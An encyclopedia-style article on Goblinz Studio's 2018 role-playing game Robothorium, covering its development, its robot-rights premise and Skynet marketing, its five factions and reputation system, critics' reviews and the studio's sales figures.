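# Robothorium: a 2018 role-playing game about a robot rights uprising

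## The studio, the setting and the idea of a robot revolution (2017 to spring 2018)

*Robothorium* is a science-fiction role-playing game by the small French company Goblinz Studio. The player plays S.A.I.A., an artificial intelligence without a body, who leads a band of robots in revolt against BreakTech, the company that manufactures them. Combat is turn-based. Between fights, the robots move from room to room through laboratories and dark city districts, breaking into security systems and deciding what to do with the people and machines they meet.

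Goblinz announced the game from Metz, in eastern France, on 4 July 2017. Family Friendly Gaming's *Robothorium Announced* (2017) gave a price of €14.99 and a planned release in mid-2018. At the Paris Games Week fair, according to OPnoobs' *Paris Games Week*, the team promised a debut on Steam, the online shop for PC games, by March 2018 at the latest. March passed without a release, and Newton (2018), in *Teaser trailer and open beta news revealed for Robothorium*, reported that an open beta weekend, in which anyone could try the unfinished game, would take place on 27 and 28 April and that Early Access would start on 7 June.

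Early Access lets developers sell a game on Steam while they are still working on it. According to GamingOnLinux's *Lead a robot revolt in Robothorium, entering Early Access in June* (2018), the developers considered the game around 90% feature complete, but they still had story work to do and some robot classes were not yet playable. They expected to need another eight to ten months. Goblinz Studio released the full version on Steam and Nintendo Switch after a little under eight months, on 31 January 2019. The usual date of 2018 therefore refers to the first sale on Steam. Goblinz Studio's own website also describes *Robothorium* as "released in 2018".

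The studio at first called the game a "roguelike" and later also a "roguelite". Both terms come from *Rogue*, a 1980 dungeon game with random levels and permanent death. A roguelite also has random levels and penalizes failure heavily, but it lets the player keep some progress between attempts. The game's levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program assembles them from random elements. This makes the game hard to balance because nobody can tune each fight in advance, and the studio gave this as one reason for selling an unfinished version. On ModDB, a site where developers post news of their games, the studio said it hoped outside players would catch its mistakes in time to correct them.

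### From dungeons to laboratories

Goblinz Studio's *Factsheet* dates the company's founding to March 2016. It describes a team spread between Luxembourg and Strasbourg, all working from home, with three people on the project and fewer than ten freelancers for work such as music, story and translation. It lists the founder, Johann Verbroucht, as producer, developer and game designer.

The studio's first game, *Dungeon Rushers* (2016), was a comedy about adventurers raiding dungeons. During its crowdfunding campaign, Thomas Frick of the studio explained in Pocket Gamer's *The Firing Line* that the game was new because players both explored dungeons and built their own, full of traps, for other players to attempt. According to Goblinz Studio's *Robothorium's Post Mortem*, a retrospective that a newly arrived marketer compiled from colleagues' messages in February 2019, the game did well and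 Verbroucht wanted to make a science-fiction one with the same code and team. But the art director of *Dungeon Rushers* was no longer available. Verbroucht hired Mathieu, a newcomer on his first project, and the team ended up redrawing every character. Reusing the old code was also harder than expected.

The date of the original idea is a little unclear. OPnoobs dates it to about March 2016, but the company itself began that month. The retrospective describes a two-year project, which, counting back from the release, would have started around the beginning of 2017.

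The resemblance to *Dungeon Rushers* was plain from the first trailer. In July 2017 GamingOnLinux guessed that the two games shared an engine, and complained that exploration looked flat, with the player clicking a circle around a map much as in the older game. By December the developers, in their first development diary on ModDB, were also calling the original exploration system too simple. They showed a new one with drones and computers to hack, patrols to foil and secret passages to find. They also seem to have dropped a futuristic version of the dungeon-building in *Dungeon Rushers*, in which players would build a factory, an orbital base or a hangar and fill it with traps and guards to stop others from stealing their data. *'Robothorium' (ALL) Scheduled For Q1 2019, Debut at Gamescom* (Rainier, 2018) reproduced publicity that August that still mentioned the feature, but the finished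 game's shop description does not.

The Steam description of *Robothorium* also lists the studio's influences. The writers it names are Terry Pratchett (for the *Discworld* novels), Isaac Asimov, Ray Bradbury, Philip K. Dick and H. G. Wells. For gameplay, it names *Darkest Dungeon*, *Final Fantasy*, *Divinity*, the *South Park* games, *Pit People*, *Chroma Squad*, *Halcyon 6*, *Battle Chasers* and *Slay the Spire*, most of which have the player manage a party through turn-based fights. The studio does not specify what it took from each. Pratchett fits least well among the writers, because *Robothorium* did not keep the comic tone of *Dungeon Rushers*. The retrospective calls *Robothorium* "serious business" by comparison and says some players did not recognise themselves in it.

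### The world of 2052

The story begins in 2052, with BreakTech flourishing thanks to thorium. Real thorium is a weakly radioactive metal that engineers have studied as a nuclear fuel, but in the game it is a seemingly unlimited source of power. According to NintyGamer's *Robothorium review switch*, robots across the world receive advanced artificial intelligence, and technology and society advance rapidly as a result. The Steam page says that "after many years of exploitation", the robots begin to protest for their rights. The protests are peaceful at first but soon escalate into riots, and repression follows. Humans now regard robots as a first-degree threat and hunt them down all over the planet.

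The studio and one reviewer differ on who began the violence. In the studio's text, the riots break out while human repression is still only "near". In Rapid Reviews UK's *Robothorium*, written by a critic partway through the campaign, repression turned a peaceful movement violent. The second version is much more sympathetic to the robots, and it may be significant that a player came away with it.

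S.A.I.A. enters at this point, with orders to end the chaos and "build a future for your robots". It must unite rebel groups that have been fighting each other over territory for months, and deal with humans and cyborgs as well as machines. (The name was written SIA in 2017 and S.I.A. in the press texts of spring 2018. OPnoobs, spelling it by ear, wrote "Saya".) A free prequel, *S.A.I.A.'s Awakening*, came out shortly before the full release and tells how the civil war started. Its central figure is Agent 22, who can carry out an assigned mission or defy the authorities.

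The robots' lives before the rebellion are described mainly in the development diaries, where the studio gave several models an invented history. The first is the W.A.R., or Wireless Artificial Replicant, an autonomous machine that could adapt to any environment. According to Goblinz Studio, Russia developed it shortly after a "Great War of Turkey" in 2028. It stands on four feet and has two visible cannons and a third hidden in its chest. The studio praises it as a piece of equipment, calling it "cheap, fast, resistant and accurate", and heads the description with the line about the smell of napalm from the film *Apocalypse Now*. "Replicant" also comes from film. It is the word for the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*, the 1982 adaptation of a novel by Dick.

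Its comrades have similar pasts. In Goblinz Studio's backstory, Brazil built the Z.E.R.K.E.R. in 2029 to chase drug traffickers through the favelas, and the last letters of its name stand for "Killer for Efficient Repression". France developed the R.I.O.T., a slow machine on caterpillar tracks, during the great uprisings of 2042 to hold back crowds of human protesters with a massive shield and tear gas. Ten years later, the same model fights for a protest movement. The exploitation in the story is therefore only partly a matter of labour, since several of the player's robots were weapons and two were used for the kind of repression they now resist.

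BreakTech also exploits humans. Goblinz Studio's *Robothorium Devlog* describes its riflemen as people "reconditioned into cyborgs", with weapons grafted into their arms. Its dog handlers were security staff who became cyborgs after severe injuries and went back to guarding company sites. The CyberGoliath ranks above them, and Goblinz Studio describes it as a metal sarcophagus around the brain of a fatally wounded war veteran. All these cyborgs keep some of their human personality and carry a chip that alters the brain. They complicate the picture of a war between two species. When BreakTech puts a veteran's brain into an armoured shell and sends it back to the front, it treats a human roughly as it treats its robots. The main conflict is therefore between BreakTech and everyone it uses, though the publicity made little of this.

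### A grievance without a proof

Nearly all of the story draws on the politics of labour and civil rights. Exploited workers demonstrate, the demonstrations become riots, and the authorities send in the police. The standard feature list includes supporting "demonstrations all around the world" among the player's activities. Pure Nintendo's critic, who sided with robots friendly to humans, mentioned encouraging protests and stealing ballot boxes, and compared the effect to a political thriller. The game's narrative designer, Quentin Lapeyre, told OPnoobs that the revolution aimed to free robots "from human oppression". Newton wrote that people treat the robots "like slaves", and hailed the players as "robotic Che Guevaras". Goblinz Studio's diary on the militant faction Supremachine, also titled *Robothorium Devlog*, refers to "emancipation" and to making robots "a respected species".

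Saying that BreakTech exploits its robots is a moral judgement, and it assumes that the robots have interests of their own that their work damages. A lathe has no such interests, so it can't be exploited in this sense. The charge therefore raises the questions of what the robots' interests are and how anyone could tell. The Steam page moves straight from exploitation to rights without mentioning consciousness or pain, or the usual subjects of a labour dispute, such as wages, hours and consent. Some critics supplied the missing step. Miketendo64's *Robothorium switch review* (2019) says the robots "have gained sentience", meaning the capacity to feel, and GamingOnLinux's *Robothorium, a sci-fi dungeon crawler has now officially left Early Access behind* (2019) says they "feel oppressed, used and abused".

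The premise of *Robothorium* assumes that robots can suffer, though one might have expected the game to treat this as a question, since its page on Goblinz Studio's website advertised "a lot of philosophy and reflection". The assumption can be defended. The protest itself is some evidence, since a machine that marches for its rights without being instructed to appears to have a view of how others treat it. A story about injustice also need not first prove that its victims can suffer, any more than a novel about a strike has to prove it of miners. But there is real doubt about whether robots can suffer, as there is not with miners.

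The team relied on sympathy instead. According to its first diary, the artists redrew the robots with more personality so that players would see them as characters rather than expendable tools for the uprising. The diaries also give some robots inner lives. Lenny, a huge military machine in Supremachine, panics at high-pitched screams and is "still traumatized by humans" after a neutron bomb went off beside him. Under the game's rules, however, S.A.I.A. handles the robots it is liberating much as an owner would. The player manages a "reserve of robots", recruits replacements at a place called the Scrapyard and fits them with better parts.

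### "In the circuits of Skynet"

The studio also promoted the game with a very different picture of artificial intelligence. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is a military computer network that starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends machines to hunt the survivors. In its press release of 22 May 2018, reproduced in RPGWatch's *Robothorium* (2018), the studio promised a game that "puts you in the circuits of Skynet". It began its Early Access launch post, ModDB's *Robothorium is out on Steam*, by asking whether readers had ever wanted to play Skynet and lead a revolution against humankind. Later in the same post, it described the robots' years of exploitation and their peaceful protest.

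A month before the press release, Verbroucht had used the same image to another end. In the statement that Newton printed on 25 April, the player enters the "circuits" of an AI "that would think about its own means of action". He followed this with three questions. Should the revolution abandon violence or encourage it? Should it break free of human ethics to build a new future? Should it be ready to sacrifice someone for the greater good? By late May the circuits belonged to Skynet, and the deliberation had gone from the sentence. The likely reason is commercial: everybody knows Skynet, and a thoughtful machine takes longer to explain. (The studio later shifted its marketing from the story towards the fighting and crafting.)

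A group can be both victim and conqueror. Oppressed groups have taken power and abused it, and Skynet, in the second Terminator film, strikes only after its frightened operators try to switch it off. A game could let the player decide whether S.A.I.A. becomes a victim or a conqueror. Verbroucht's first and third questions, which any human liberation movement might face, suit that design well.

The fit is worse for the revolution's target. The grievance is against a manufacturer and the forces that protect it, but the line used in nearly all the publicity advertises a "revolution against Humankind". Nothing in the premise justifies the larger target. The premise also reverses the films, because here humans do the hunting. The two pictures combine awkwardly, as in the phrase "robotic overmind fighting for robot rights" from Rose's *Roguelike RPG Robothorium Approaches Early Access*.

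Verbroucht's second question is more fundamental than the other two. Robots who demand rights are appealing to a standard that both sides can recognise, that humans ought to stop because what they are doing is wrong. If the robots reject human morality altogether, they lose their grounds for accusing BreakTech, and only a contest of strength remains, which is Skynet's position. The premise also allows a more sympathetic reading. Newton's paraphrase has the robots casting off their "human moral and ethical programming", and a manufacturer could well install a morality in its products to keep them obedient. Rejecting it would then be part of becoming free, and the robots could still hold, for their own reasons, that exploitation is wrong.

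S.A.I.A. fits the role of victim least. Verbroucht told Rainier in August 2018 that the player's character was an AI "designed to lead a robotic revolution", and NintyGamer describes it as created to give robots hope. In this account, unlike the W.A.R. or the R.I.O.T., it has not spent years in servitude. The robots it is supposed to unite disagree on whether to use violence at all.

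## The five factions and the reputation system, as designed and as played

The robots' disagreement over violence separates two of the game's five factions, the organised groups whose support S.A.I.A. can win or lose. Supremachine is the militant one. Its creed is "The robots or nothing", and its leader, a robot named Halt, believes that robots cannot free themselves without violence. Goblinz Studio describes him as devoted to the robots' survival and well-being, but willing to execute his opponents. Halt took in Lenny, the traumatised military robot, after the neutron bomb burned out some of Lenny's circuits. This was kind, but it also gave Halt an explosives specialist who can blow up a city from miles away.

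The Humanobots appear to be the peaceful alternative. Miketendo64 describes a faction of robots that prefers peace and prosperity to war, and Pure Nintendo's critic probably stole ballot boxes for the same group in the game. Neither reviewer names the faction, but of the five only the Humanobots fit. Stealing ballot boxes can be nonviolent, but it is still election fraud, so even the game's moderates go beyond persuasion.

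BioThorium and CyberRights oppose each other over cyborgs. BioThorium exists to find a vaccine against "virus C", which at first infected only cyborgs but has mutated and can now kill any biological host. Soraya Rafi leads the search under the motto "Science. Vitality. Survival." Because the virus came from cyborgs, she experiments on them, and she considers this necessary whatever the consequences. Her direct opponent, according to the studio on ModDB, is Craig Hashan, who leads CyberRights, the cyborgs' own faction.

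A vaccine would presumably protect cyborgs too, so a cyborg could want it and still object to how Rafi is getting it. Medical ethicists have long argued over whether researchers may harm a few people to save many. Rafi would clearly answer yes to Verbroucht's question about sacrifice. Robots have the least at stake, since a virus that needs a biological host should not infect them. S.A.I.A. is therefore a powerful outsider deciding what may happen to somebody else's body, which is roughly the position humans have held towards robots.

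Cyborgs are the story's second mistreated group, and their position may be worse than the robots'. BreakTech rebuilds injured guards and dying veterans as weapons, and Rafi uses cyborgs as test subjects. The forces that hunt the player include communications units, which are cyborgs with a terminal grafted to the spine. The studio introduced these units on ModDB alongside the police of United Humanity, an intergovernmental body that keeps international order. The player's robots have to shoot many of these cyborgs. Even so, Gaming Cypher's *ROBOTHORIUM Review for Mac on Steam* treats cyborg rights and the virus as side-plots.

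The Chip, the last of the five, claims to be neutral. Its founder, Jeff Wiedemann, saw the rise of the opposition groups as a business opportunity, and his motto is "Neither flesh nor cogs in a banknote". He runs the black market, repairs broken robots and sometimes improves them so that they sell for more. According to the studio's diary on ModDB, he operates outside the law, but BreakTech, the robots' manufacturer, leaves him alone because it needs his spare parts. The player, who leads the robot revolution, relies on Wiedemann for the workshop, used to make equipment, and the hangar, used to repair, buy and sell robots.

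Only two of the five factions, Supremachine and the Humanobots, have robots as their main cause. Rafi wants a vaccine, Hashan speaks for cyborgs and Wiedemann wants money. Save or Quit's *PREVIEW*, written about the Early Access version, therefore oversimplifies when it says that all five want equality for robots and differ only over the means. According to NintyGamer, some factions are complete opposites, so a favour for one damages relations with the other. The studio said Rafi and Hashan were such a pair. Halt and the Humanobots look like another, judging by their aims.

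### A mission from start to finish

The campaign opens with a prison break. In the version that Save or Quit played, the player picks three of six robots and leads them out. Later, the player can form teams of up to five robots from assault, defence and support models.

After the escape, the player chooses missions on a world map. Main missions advance the story, and secondary ones provide experience and equipment. According to Goblinz Studio's *Robothorium patch notes 076*, two secondary missions are always available once the player completes a first Rescue mission. One matches the level of the team's strongest robot, and the other is easier.

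Inside a mission the team advances one room at a time. A room may be empty or contain enemies, a trap or an object such as a container or a security camera, and the player usually finds out only on entering. Hacking a camera reveals the part of the level it covers. Save or Quit's critic complained that the team often walked into the trap before it found the camera. GamingOnLinux's *Turn based RPG dungeon cralwer Robothorium is now in Early Access* (2018) also complained that traps simply went off and the player could not counter them. The studio seems to have responded, since by the time NintyGamer reviewed the full release, players could try to disarm a trap, though extra enemies might appear if they failed.

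Many actions, such as hacking a system or rescuing a robot, depend on a wheel of chance with a green section for success and a red one for failure. Miketendo64 reports odds between 50/50 and 75/25, and says the less likely results usually bring better rewards. Pure Nintendo's critic mentions contaminating an air supply to weaken the enemies on the map, and warns that a failed attempt could badly damage the player's party. The wheel appeared even when success was certain until the studio removed it from those cases in an update reproduced on SteamDB.

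Combatants take turns in order of speed and do not change position. A robot can use a basic attack, one of three skills the player has chosen from six, or a special attack that needs charging. Damage first reduces the robot's shield, which partly recovers every round, and then its structure. Structure does not recover during the mission, so an early failure at the wheel can decide a fight several rooms later.

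Each skill also adds points to a robot's overload gauge. At 100 points, the robot loses its next turn and the gauge returns to zero. For most models, a basic attack lowers the gauge, so the player has to mix basic attacks with stronger moves. Enemies can overload too.

### How reputation works

Reputation is the player's standing with each faction. In its diary on Supremachine, Goblinz Studio explained that a player's choices and actions raise it with one group instead of another. Reputation influences the storyline, the type of missions that come next and the "inspectable elements" in the levels, which are objects that robots can examine or use. NintyGamer adds that friendly factions grant perks, and recommends that players stay with one faction until they reach rank 3.

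Goblinz Studio's *Robothorium devlog update 094* contains figures for three factions' bonuses, because the team was weakening them:

| Faction | Bonus before the update | Bonus after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Supremachine | +20 to a demonstration's chance of success | +10 |
| CyberRights | Enemies always start surprised | 65% chance that they do |
| BioThorium | Three threats revealed at the start of a mission | Two threats |

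The same update made demonstrations harder for everyone. Their basic chance of success fell from 70–90% to 60–80%, and the maximum fell from 100% to 95%, so no player could be sure of a successful protest any more. If the Supremachine bonus adds percentage points, its supporters' chance fell from 90–100% to 70–90%. It is a little strange that the faction most committed to violence is the one that helps demonstrations succeed. The SteamDB notes also mention a third-level bonus from "The Piece" that affects goods on the black market. This is probably the Chip under an earlier name or a stray translation, as the French *pièce* can mean a coin or a spare part.

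The listed bonuses have little to do with what the factions believe. They make missions safer or protests more reliable, so a player could back Rafi's experiments on cyborgs just to learn where two traps are. This gives players who don't care about the politics a reason to take sides, but they can do so without thinking about the issues.

NintyGamer's review gives an example of how reputation changes during play. The critic's team downloaded data from a military console, and the player could send it to one of two faction leaders. The game listed them by first name without showing their factions. If the names were Soraya and Craig, for example, the player would be choosing between the scientist who experiments on cyborgs and the man who defends them, but would have to remember who they were to know that. The critic called the choice a coin-toss.

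The other example is killing cyborgs, which makes CyberRights hate the player. The game gives no warning here either, but players can easily guess that a group that defends cyborgs will object to their deaths. The penalty probably applies only to killings the player could have avoided. BreakTech's riflemen and dog handlers are cyborgs whom the player has to fight, and staying on good terms with Hashan would be nearly impossible if those deaths counted. NintyGamer mentions killing cyborgs among the decisions that players make while exploring, which fits this reading.

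### What Early Access added

The version that went on sale in June 2018 included the factions, but their stories were unfinished. Over the summer, the studio first extended the main plot with a mission about Sarah Simov. She breaks into BreakTech's most secret laboratory to find out why her father Alan, who created S.A.I.A., has disappeared.

This mission introduced the game's first bosses, M.A.I.A. and G.A.I.A. They are twin artificial intelligences, although the game's makers advertised it as a revolution against humankind. Their names echo S.A.I.A.'s, and Goblinz Studio hinted that players would find them "way too familiar". The twins share their life points and benefit from overload, which makes them skip a turn but restores their shield. They then recover completely unless the player breaks the shield before the turn ends.

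Goblinz Studio listed the rest of the summer's work in a newsletter: second missions for CyberRights and BioThorium, a city setting called the Ghetto, and votes that let a Twitch streamer's viewers choose certain actions. It also added a harder difficulty level, "Revolution", on which the player permanently loses destroyed robots instead of repairing them at base. Second missions for the Humanobots and Supremachine followed, as did the Metabot, a strange machine that robots might meet while exploring.

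The number of playable robots grew more slowly than planned. Goblinz Studio promised ten classes in its May announcement, *Robothorium puts players in the role of Skynet 7th June on Steam* (2018), but Save or Quit found six. The studio then added the S.O.N.G., which raises and lowers the overload of friends and enemies, and announced the G.U.A.R.D., a huge British machine that manages shields. These two would bring the total to eight, the number now given on the Steam page.

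In the autumn Goblinz Studio announced final missions for four factions, each with a boss fight and an ending to the faction's story. According to its news list on ModDB, the studio worked first on the missions for the Humanobots and Supremachine, then on those for CyberRights and BioThorium. The Chip, a dealer who will work for any paying customer and has no revolution to complete, did not get a final mission, though it features in a mission about some diagrams. The studio kept the endings secret and told players that they would decide the outcome of the uprising. Gaming Cypher's critic, who found much of the game monotonous, thought the story improved late on, when conspiracies and lies come to light and the future of the world is at risk.

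The last addition before the full release was the prequel, *S.A.I.A.'s Awakening*, a visual novel in which the player mostly reads and occasionally makes a decision. The player is Agent 22, a spy sent by a man called Jaklov to watch Alan, presumably Alan Simov. The prequel's Steam page advertises several endings and some hidden ways to lose. *Robothorium* opens with the civil war already under way, so presumably Agent 22 cannot prevent it and the endings differ only in how the agent gets there. Steam no longer offers the prequel.

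### Whether the choices matter

The studio told players in its diary on Supremachine that "every choice matters". It still promises on Steam that each choice will affect the random generation of levels and the missions that follow, as well as relations with the five factions.

The player's decisions do have some effect in Robothorium. Gaming Cypher's critic saw alliances strengthen or turn sour, which changed the missions on offer and the bonuses. NintyGamer's critic reports that the story changes with the player's choices. The notes for update 0.9.4 list a fix for the second CyberRights mission, where players could get stuck after betraying either the humans or the cyborgs, so the studio evidently built that mission with more than one way through it. Miketendo64's critic nevertheless writes that decisions never seemed to have much impact.

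One possible explanation is that players could not see the consequences of their choices. The military console is the clearest case, because the player doesn't know what effect the choice will have. Miketendo64's critic had similar trouble elsewhere in the game, and upgraded robots by looking for green numbers and plus signs without understanding what they meant. Somebody playing this way could easily miss a change in reputation.

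Procedural generation makes the problem worse. A computer terminal may appear in the next laboratory because Halt now trusts S.A.I.A., or by chance. Players would notice a new door or a missing guard on a second visit to a hand-designed level, but here the levels change between visits anyway. At least in the early version, players also could not easily test a decision by trying it both ways, because the game did not save during a mission and abandoned the mission if they quit.

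Hidden consequences do not explain everything, though. NintyGamer's critic understood the system well, including its ranks and perks, and still called the factions "interesting, but not that impactful". That understanding makes the review stronger evidence against the studio's promise than Miketendo64's complaint. The review also suggests that the consequences were real but small.

A faction's favour can change which mission comes next, but the player will still move through similar rooms and fight similar enemies, so a mission for Halt may well feel like a mission for Rafi. NintyGamer's critic counted six types of enemy apart from bosses, and found that most levels looked like a sterile laboratory. Pure Nintendo's critic objected that a city in Dubai had the same background as one in Germany.

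Chance also weakens the connection. A player can decide to rescue a robot, but the wheel determines whether the rescue works. That is reasonable for a story about an uprising, where good intentions often fail, but the player may remember an unlucky spin more clearly than the decision that came before it.

Pure Nintendo's critic enjoyed the choices most, and said that only the story made the game worth continuing. The critic mostly enjoyed the protests and thefts themselves, whether or not they changed the next level. Miketendo64's critic wanted decisions to have lasting effects but found none. The two reviews are compatible, because a choice can be enjoyable to make even if it changes very little.

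The studio could have fixed the console easily by showing each leader's faction next to the name. Larger consequences would have required new places, enemies and scenes for every branch of the story. That was a lot of work for such a small team, and no single player would have seen most of it.

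## Release, reviews and the studio's own verdict (January 2019 to 2026)

The full version of *Robothorium* went on sale on 31 January 2019 at a list price of $14.99. Steam 250, a site that tracks games on Steam, lists a launch discount of 20%. According to Goblinz Studio, about 30 streamers were ready to play the game around its release. The game got less attention from the press. Nintendo Life, one of the larger Nintendo sites, listed it without reviewing it, and led its roundup of that week's releases with *Wargroove*, another turn-based strategy game.

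Most of the reviews came from small sites that specialise in Nintendo, so most critics played the Switch version. The earliest review on OpenCritic, which collects reviews from many outlets, is dated 5 February, when Nintendo World Report gave the game 8/10. Killa Penguin gave it 6/10 a day later, and Pure Nintendo gave it the same score on 16 March. OpenCritic also lists scores of 6.5/10 from The Nintendo Nomad and Nindie Spotlight. Miketendo64, whose review OpenCritic does not list, gave the game 6/10 in March. The six scores average 6.5, and all except Nintendo World Report's are within half a point of that.

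Two other reviews gave no score. NintyGamer's critic advised readers to wait for a sale. GamingOnLinux's writer, one of the few to cover the PC version, called it "a fun experience".

### What the critics thought

The premise appealed to critics more than the script did. Pure Nintendo's critic called the story an interesting tale of political intrigue. NintyGamer's critic found it generic and unlikely to impress science fiction readers, but good enough to hold a player's interest. Rapid Reviews UK's critic stopped caring after about four hours. Miketendo64's critic, who headed the review "Robo-bore-ium", thought the world colourful and deep but the dialogue wordy and too full of talk about the uprising. All four treated the uprising as a setting and judged it by whether it kept them playing. None of them discussed whether machines could have rights or compared the robots with real artificial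 intelligence.

Opinions differed most over combat. NintyGamer's critic enjoyed finding robots whose skills strengthened each other, and GamingOnLinux's writer liked deciding whether to attack the strongest enemies or their support units first. Pure Nintendo's critic saw only "an illusion of strategy", because every battle could be won by weakening the enemies with effects such as corrosion and then hitting them hard. This was slow, as the enemies had so much health. Miketendo64's critic won the early fights by picking moves at random.

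Nintendo World Report's critic seems to have noticed the same thing and liked it. In the line OpenCritic quotes, the critic recommends *Robothorium* to people who want a casual dungeon game they can play "in cruise control". Rapid Reviews UK's critic thought the fights were basic but fine for a quick half hour. The highest score and some of the complaints may therefore both be responses to the same undemanding combat.

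Part of the trouble may be that players never found some of the skills. NintyGamer's critic did not discover how to swap a robot's three active skills for its other three until around level 7, nearly halfway through the game. Rapid Reviews UK's critic wrote that each class has four ordinary moves and a special one. Those four are the basic attack and three skills, so this critic may never have found the other three. Save or Quit's preview had pointed out in 2018 that the interface did not mention them. Swapping also cost in-game money, which discouraged players from experimenting.

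Repetition was the most common complaint. NintyGamer found that the game dragged towards level 20, after hours of the same enemies in the same laboratories, and Pure Nintendo's reviewer could not concentrate on it for long sessions. GamingOnLinux disagreed, saying that exploration never became boring and that the game was worth playing more than once.

The game's look also divided critics. NintyGamer found it cohesive, and Rapid Reviews UK praised the character design. Miketendo64's critic found the battle animations stiff and was reminded of browser games from the early 2000s, and also noticed that the characters shown in conversations looked as though a different artist had drawn them.

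Few reviewers disliked the music, a synthesizer score in the style of 1980s science-fiction films. It was NintyGamer's favourite part of the game, and Rapid Reviews UK's critic noticed it from the opening scene. Miketendo64's critic said the sound suited the setting but was unremarkable.

The interface worked less well on the Switch than on PC. NintyGamer's critic thought it had clearly been designed for a mouse. A useless mouse pointer sometimes appeared in the menus, some text was too small to read comfortably in handheld mode, and the target cursor reset after every turn, so the player had to keep reselecting the same enemy. Miketendo64's critic complained of slow menus and small, unexplained icons. Rapid Reviews UK's critic, also playing on the Switch, had no trouble comparing equipment because the game highlights better items. On PC, Save or Quit's critic found the interface easy to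 use, with helpful explanations popping up almost everywhere.

Crashes were the most serious fault. Killa Penguin's critic finished the game once with only minor bugs, but could not finish it a second time. According to the extract on OpenCritic, some level layouts crashed every time. The game kept a single automatic save, so a player who reached one of these layouts could be stuck permanently. Procedural generation probably made the crashes harder to catch, since testers could not visit every possible layout. The crashes also undermined the studio's promise about choices, because a second playthrough is the obvious way to see what happens if S.A.I.A. supports somebody else.

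The game crashed every time NintyGamer's critic tried to open the Chip's black market. Rapid Reviews UK's critic reported occasional freezes, and crashes when certain settings were on.

### What Early Access fixed

Save or Quit recommended the unfinished game "only just" in 2018 and hoped it would improve. The full version was better in several ways, with new robot classes, the "Revolution" difficulty level, the chance to disarm traps and better equipment. Save or Quit had called the loot boring and the crafting limited, but NintyGamer found sets of armour that changed how a robot's skills worked and thought them worth collecting. The studio may also have corrected the script, since the preview mentions glaring grammatical errors, while the critics of 2019 complained about the length of the dialogue instead.

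In June 2018, GamingOnLinux's writer liked the skills and the look of the robots but called the game simplistic and objected to the word "roguelike" in its advertising. By the full release, the same writer said the game had gone from rather basic to offering a great many options.

The 2019 reviews also repeated the preview's complaints about the small pool of enemies and the reliance on strengthening and weakening effects, and the extra skills were still easy to miss. Save or Quit's critic disliked that enemies levelled up with the player's strongest robot, which took away any feeling of progress. The studio's easier secondary missions may have helped a little.

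The online arena had its own problems in the preview. The computer controlled the other player's robots, and the game chose opponents without regard to level, so many fights were one-sided. The arena gets little coverage in reviews of the full version.

The preview mentions areas that failed to unlock and abilities that did not work as described. The crashes on Switch were worse. Early Access was only on PC, so the players who tested the game for eight months could not have found faults specific to the Switch version.

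Players on Steam were divided too. Steam labelled *Robothorium* "Mixed" in March 2026, when it had 245 reviews, and still did in June, when it had 248. "Mixed" means that between 40% and 69% of reviews are positive, counting only reviews by people who bought the game on Steam. Steam 250 also counted reviews by people who got the game in other ways, such as with a key from another shop. In June 2026, 262 of the 373 reviews it counted (70.2%) were positive, which puts the game close to the upper edge of "Mixed".

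### The studio's retrospective

The figures in Goblinz Studio's own account are dated 20 February 2019, before Pure Nintendo and Miketendo64 published their reviews. The marketer who compiled the account gathered opinions privately so that colleagues would influence each other less. This made it candid, but it mostly records what the team felt. For example, it includes no survey of players to show why people had not bought the game.

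Goblinz Studio blamed weak creative direction at the start for many of the later problems. It says people were unsure where the project was going, which hurt both the writing and the art. Redrawing the characters was exhausting, and some team members took it badly. The new art helped, but players still showed little interest. Inexperience also left the game looking less polished than the team wanted.

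The studio's second explanation was that the writing was "a bit disconnected from the gameplay". Joining random missions to the story was hard, and the marketer calls the result "quite deceiving", probably meaning "disappointing" (*décevant* in French). The studio also felt that the science fiction did not interest players and that the serious tone had put some of them off.

This was hard because a writer knows much less about what the player has already seen when a program arranges the rooms. In a level laid out by hand, the writer can place a revelation behind a particular door and know what the player saw on the way there. With rooms arranged by a program, it is safer to put the story into conversations that make sense in any laboratory, which may be one reason the dialogue became so long.

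Goblinz Studio concluded during the project that the best thing about *Robothorium* was its gameplay, including skill trees, crafting and loot, and moved its marketing away from robots and story. In May 2018 its feature list began with "Lead your own robotic revolution". A later list, reproduced in ModDB's *Release trailer Robothorium is coming on Steam Switch on 31th of January*, starts with turn-based fights and omits the revolution. But the change was never complete. Miketendo64's *Robothorium begins its revolution on Switch on Jan 31st* (2019) still included the invitation to "become the new Skynet", and today's Steam page lists the revolution first again.

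The critics only partly support the studio's view. NintyGamer's critic agreed that the game had solid tactics beneath a basic story, but Pure Nintendo's thought nearly the opposite. The studio and some critics may have differed because the developers knew all the skills and how to combine them, while new players did not. The game may have had more depth than many reviewers found, in which case teaching players better would have helped more than new advertising.

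The team was happier with its working methods. It finished the game in two years, alongside other projects and without "crunch", the long periods of overtime common in the games industry. Colleagues valued the freedom and trust, although working from home did not suit everyone. The studio believed Early Access had made the fights better balanced. Bastien, a team member, collected bug reports and tried to answer every review, which the studio thought had improved the game's rating. A coupon offer with *Chroma Squad*, one of the game's inspirations, brought significant sales.

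Goblinz Studio concluded that a team should prepare its creative direction seriously, since this time is rarely wasted, and that the narration has to fit the gameplay. It also concluded that some games play very well but do not attract people, and that sometimes a team can only accept this and finish the project.

### Sales and costs

Goblinz Studio had sold roughly 14,000 copies across all platforms by 20 February 2019, three weeks after the full release and more than eight months after the start of Early Access. The game had few buyers in France, and the studio did not know why. Sales in China were also low, which the studio attributed to issues with its publisher there. After 63 news posts on Steam, the game had about 800 followers on Twitter and 400 on Facebook.

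The studio puts the production budget at about 180,000, and translation and marketing at about 35,000 each. It does not name the currency, which was presumably the euro, or say whether the production budget includes the other two amounts. It also does not give its actual revenue.

Even so, 14,000 copies at about €15 each would have brought in at most €210,000. If every shop kept 30%, as Steam normally does, €147,000 of that would be left for the studio. The table compares this with the costs, assuming they are in euros.

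| | Three separate budgets | Production budget includes the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | €250,000 | €180,000 |
| Most the studio could have received | €147,000 | €147,000 |
| Shortfall | €103,000 | €33,000 |
| Full-price copies needed to break even | about 23,800 | about 17,100 |

The real shortfall was probably larger. Some buyers paid less because of the launch discount or a coupon, others presumably asked for refunds, and European prices include sales tax. Unless the studio had other income from the game, such as a grant, *Robothorium* had not yet paid for itself.

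This makes it odd that the studio wrote of "okay revenue" for a project of this length. The marketer may have meant income before costs, or may have been counting on later sales. The budgets also show that the studio spent about as much on translation as on marketing. A wordy script is more expensive to translate, yet the team had come to believe that players were not interested in the story.

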